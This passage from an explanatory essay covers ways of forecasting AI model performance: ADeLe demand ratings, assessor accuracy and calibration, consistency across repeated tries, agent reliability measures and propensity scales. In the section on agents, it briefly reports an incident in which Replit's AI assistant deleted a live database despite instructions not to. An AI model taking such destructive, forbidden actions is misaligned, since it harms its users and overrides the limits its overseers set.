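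Next, the researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the items. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they measured its success rate at each level of that scale, leaving out items with a higher level on any other scale. Otherwise, failing a chemistry question because of its difficult mathematics would lower the model's estimated knowledge of chemistry. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, like the one Kearns used but without the allowance for guessing. The model's ability on the scale is the demand level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

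Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the items at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. It averaged 62% on the 3,785 items used to estimate this ability. If a tester repeated the 699 level-5 items 500 times, those items would make up about 99% of the set, and the average would fall to roughly the model's accuracy at level 5, which is below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the model would get the same share right at each level.

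This illustrates the difference between performance and ability, but it is an easy case because a copy of an item is exactly as hard as the original. If the tester added different level-5 items that were harder for Llama, the curve would move. The estimate is stable only if items with the same rating are about equally hard for the model. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the way they leave out items makes the estimates depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. Still, their method needs only one model's results to produce its profile, whereas factor models infer abilities from the scores of many models, and their results can change when new models are added.

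Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can suggest why the model failed. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the second ability is the likely cause, because it is the only one below the level demanded. The same comparison can explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, got 61.8% on the easier set of OlymMATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the harder set. Many easier items demand level 3 reasoning, while the harder ones mostly demand level 4. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model's success rate falls most steeply between these levels.

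Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes this as resolving a long-running debate about whether AI can reason, because the two sides had relied on tests with very different demands. That difference explains how the same model can score well on some tests and poorly on others. It doesn't show that a model solves level-3 problems by reasoning, which some critics doubt even though they accept that it solves them.

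### Forecasting single items

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates whether a given model will answer a given item correctly. A company could use a good assessor to choose the best model for each question or to send doubtful questions to a person. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each item's 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared it with two assessors that used the items' wording. One was a random forest trained on numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small language model trained to predict the result from the item's text.

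They measured two qualities of the forecasts. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well an assessor separates successes from failures. If every success is paired with every failure, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast. Suppose an assessor gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items the model gets right, and 0.8 and 0.3 to two it gets wrong. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

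The second measure is calibration error. The researchers group items with similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |*y*<sub>b</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>|.

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of items in group *b*, *N* is the total, *y*<sub>b</sub> is the success rate and *c*<sub>b</sub> is the average forecast. If 60 items have a forecast of 90% but a success rate of 80%, and 40 have a forecast of 30% but a success rate of 35%, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

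The table shows averages over the 15 models, giving more weight to models that got more items right. "Familiar tasks" means new items from tasks that the assessor had trained on. In the other two tests, the researchers kept entire tasks or benchmarks out of its training.

| Assessor's information | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
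| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Summaries of the words | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| | Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Full text, read by a language model | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast for every item gives an AUROC of 0.5 in every column, because identical forecasts can't separate the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong. This forecast is still well calibrated on familiar tasks, so a low calibration error means little without a good AUROC.

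On familiar tasks, the language model separated successes from failures as well as the demand levels did, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor. The demand levels are most useful on new benchmarks, where the summaries of words do no better than chance. An assessor that learns from wording can pick up cues that work only for the benchmarks it has seen, much as models themselves do.

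On familiar tasks, the assessor gave GPT-4o a more than 90% chance of success on about a third of the items. The assessor's forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, so GPT-4o must have got roughly 95% of those items right, compared with 71% overall. A company could let the model handle those items and check the rest more carefully.

### Microsoft's 88%

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the research, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy", including for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The figure almost certainly comes from an AUROC. The preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama, but on familiar tasks. For GPT-4o, the AUROC is 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

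An AUROC of 0.88 means that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, can be estimated from the spread of the forecasts for GPT-4o. Predicting success whenever the forecast is above 50%, and failure otherwise, would be right about 83% of the time. Predicting success for every item would be right 71% of the time, so using the assessor removes about two fifths of the errors made by always predicting success.

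The 0.88 comes from a random forest that never uses the model's ability profile, although Microsoft also says that the forecasts come from comparing that profile with a task's demands. Zhou and colleagues did test a simple formula that makes this comparison. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.76 on average, on the same items that they had used to estimate the abilities. The profile is therefore a fairly good basis for forecasts, but the random forest gives the best results and is harder to interpret.

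### What the eighteen scales add

Much simpler information predicts success surprisingly well on familiar tasks, where an assessor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached an AUROC of 0.74. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on new benchmarks. These three features are not abilities that benchmarks claim to measure, so success on common benchmarks depends a good deal on how familiar, long and guessable the items are.

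The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions from this rating alone had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the full set of ratings. (The supplement seems to have swapped its captions for new tasks and new benchmarks, so these figures follow the comparison values printed beside them rather than the captions.) On new benchmarks, where good forecasts matter most, the extra ratings raised the AUROC by only about 0.05 on average.

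The benefit of using all the scales also varied between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on new benchmarks rose from 0.73 with the difficulty rating alone to 0.83 with all the scales. For the two largest of DeepSeek's small reasoning models, the difficulty rating alone did slightly better. Reasoning models were generally harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks but only 0.71 on new benchmarks.

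Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of hard items. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the items correctly and still succeeded fairly often at level 5, which left few failures to learn from. The shortage would be worse for today's leading models, because the 15 models tested all date from early 2025 or before. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, and they suggest adding items from harder benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam.

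The method needs a capable language model to rate the items, but it doesn't depend on a particular one. GPT-4o rated the items and was also the easiest of the 15 models to forecast, which raises the concern that the results depend on using it as the rater. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, GPT-4o was still the easiest to forecast on familiar tasks, and the average AUROCs hardly changed. With a much smaller Llama model as the rater, the averages fell to 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks.

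ADeLe covers only text, so it leaves out mistakes in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Its coverage of text is also uneven. Only about 300 items require substantial reasoning about other people, so forecasts of how a model would handle a story like Adu's flower would rest on little evidence.

### Right once and right every time

Even when an assessor is perfectly calibrated and forecasts a 90% chance of success, the user still doesn't know whether the next try will succeed. If tries are independent, the chance that eight out of eight succeed is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, but at least one succeeds almost every time. Researchers who report the chance of at least one success are describing the best a model can do, while someone who wants to automate a task needs to know the chance that every try succeeds.

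Repeated tries at the same item may not be independent. Suppose two models both average 90%. The first has a 90% chance of getting any item right on each try, while the second always gets the same 90% of items right and always fails the rest. If each model tries every item eight times, the first gets all eight tries right on 43% of items and the second on 90%. The second model is also much easier to predict, because one try at an item shows how it will do on that item in future.

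To tell these cases apart, testers have to repeat items. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times. If a model is right *c* times out of *n*, the chance that *k* tries chosen at random from the *n* are all right is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a model that is right five times out of six, the chance for four tries is 5/15, or one third. The chance that at least one of the four is right is 100%, since only one try failed. The table shows the averages for six models. The last column requires 16 right answers: four tries on each of the four variants in a family.

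| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

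GPT-6.2 Astra behaves almost exactly like the second imaginary model. Its first three figures are nearly the same, so when it fails a prompt, it nearly always fails it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gets a prompt right on one try and wrong on another. Small differences between models become much larger in the last column, where all 16 answers have to be right. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind Astra on one try but 29.4 points behind in that column. Part of that gap comes from refusals, since Opus declined to answer 1.6% of the time and Astra never did.

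A model that is consistent on each prompt can still be hard to predict on a slightly different one. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of prompts. If its failures on the four variants in a family always occurred together, it would also get all 16 answers right in 93.8% of families. If they were unrelated, it would do so in 0.938<sup>4</sup>, or 77.4%, of families. It actually did so in 80.5%, which is much closer to the result for unrelated failures. A tester who sees that Carbon can't count the mugs in one picture therefore learns little about whether it can count them in the next.

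This limits methods like ADeLe. Zhou and colleagues point out that two very similar wordings would typically get the same demand levels, even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. An assessor that uses only those levels couldn't forecast the difference. But different models tend to fail on the same variant, so the failures aren't random. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt at least once, and that prompt accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. Other models' results on the exact prompt might therefore improve a forecast where ratings of its demands can't.

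A forecast also has to specify a model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for getting everything right in a family fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so the exam contains more weak spots than everyday use would. These failure rates therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Most of the models compared came out after the researchers had written the prompts, so the weak spots persisted in later models.

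### Agents and longer tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software over many steps, and a single mistake can undo its earlier work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An average success rate would count this deletion as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

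One framework for agents borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it handles reworded instructions, renamed fields or a tool that stops responding. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The framework leaves safety out of the overall score because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time would have a good average.

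If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its tries at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

This is 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.64 when *p* is 0.9, and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, which is reasonable if the aim is to know what it will do.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but some tend to rise with it. An agent's consistency score rises from 0.04 to 0.64 as its success rate on a task rises from 60% to 90%. Their measure of predictability also tends to rise with accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that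 succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that does the same at 95% scores 0.95, although neither agent's stated confidence helps predict which tasks it will fail. Higher accuracy should have raised these scores automatically, so the small overall improvement is more discouraging than it first appears.

Newer models are more reliable on simple questions. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of question families in which every answer was right rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those questions need only one answer and no tools, so the gains may not carry over to agents.

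METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how performance changes with the length of a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This resembles an ability score in ADeLe, with time as the only demand. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is shorter. Kelly and colleagues cite METR's research as evidence that reliability drops sharply as tasks get longer.

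If a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task that takes *t* hours is 0.5<sup>*t*/10</sup>. That chance is 80% for a task of about 3.2 hours and 99% for a task of just under nine minutes. METR fits a curve to actual results instead of assuming a constant risk, so its figures may not follow this pattern. But a user who needs a model to be right nearly every time should expect a horizon far shorter than the 50% one.

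The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to some model failures. People typically took about a minute on a visual or spatial prompt from Humanity's First Exam, so a forecast based only on time would have predicted almost no errors on such prompts.

### Tendencies as well as abilities

Two models with the same knowledge can get different results because one tends to guess and the other to decline, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini did on short factual questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and proposes scales for them. In the usual statistical models, more ability is never a disadvantage, but a language model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

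In one of their examples, a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. The right choice requires a level of caution between two limits, which the researchers call the ideal band. With *θ* for the model's propensity and *l* and *u* for the lower and upper limits, their formula is

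*P* = *A* × *σ*(*s*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*s*(*u* − *θ*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

The probability of success *P* is close to 1 in the middle of the band, about 0.5 at either limit, and near 0 far outside. The factor *A* makes the peak exactly 1, and *s* sets how sharply *P* falls. If there is no upper limit, the last part of the formula equals 1 and the rest is the ordinary curve for an ability.

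The width of the band depends on the item. Suppose a model that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this preference for a colour along with risk aversion, extraversion and the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 estimated each item's band from written rubrics. The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated how far each model had shifted. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than either alone.

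This supports measuring both, but the experiment made propensities unusually easy to detect. The researchers induced them deliberately and used simple questions so that lack of ability would rarely cause a failure. A model's ordinary propensities are probably weaker, and on hard questions a tester may struggle to tell whether a propensity or missing knowledge caused a failure.

### Does prediction need a verdict on understanding?

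ADeLe's forecasts use ratings of an item and a record of what the model got right before. They don't depend on whether anyone believes the model understands its subject. Someone who wants to know whether a model will process tomorrow's invoices correctly can therefore get a good answer without settling the philosophical disputes about understanding.

When we judge that a person understands a subject, we can predict how they will do on many questions nobody has asked yet, without making a separate forecast for each. With a model, success on one variant of a question is weaker evidence of success on the others, so testers have to check more of these predictions directly.

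Past results are least useful when conditions change in a way that no earlier test item covered. An assessor trained on the record of the taxi model that learned from shortest routes would have been badly wrong once there were detours. The same-place test would have given a warning, but it also showed flaws in the model trained on random walks, which handled detours well. A tester can use knowledge of a model's internal map to choose which new conditions to try, but still has to test the model under them.
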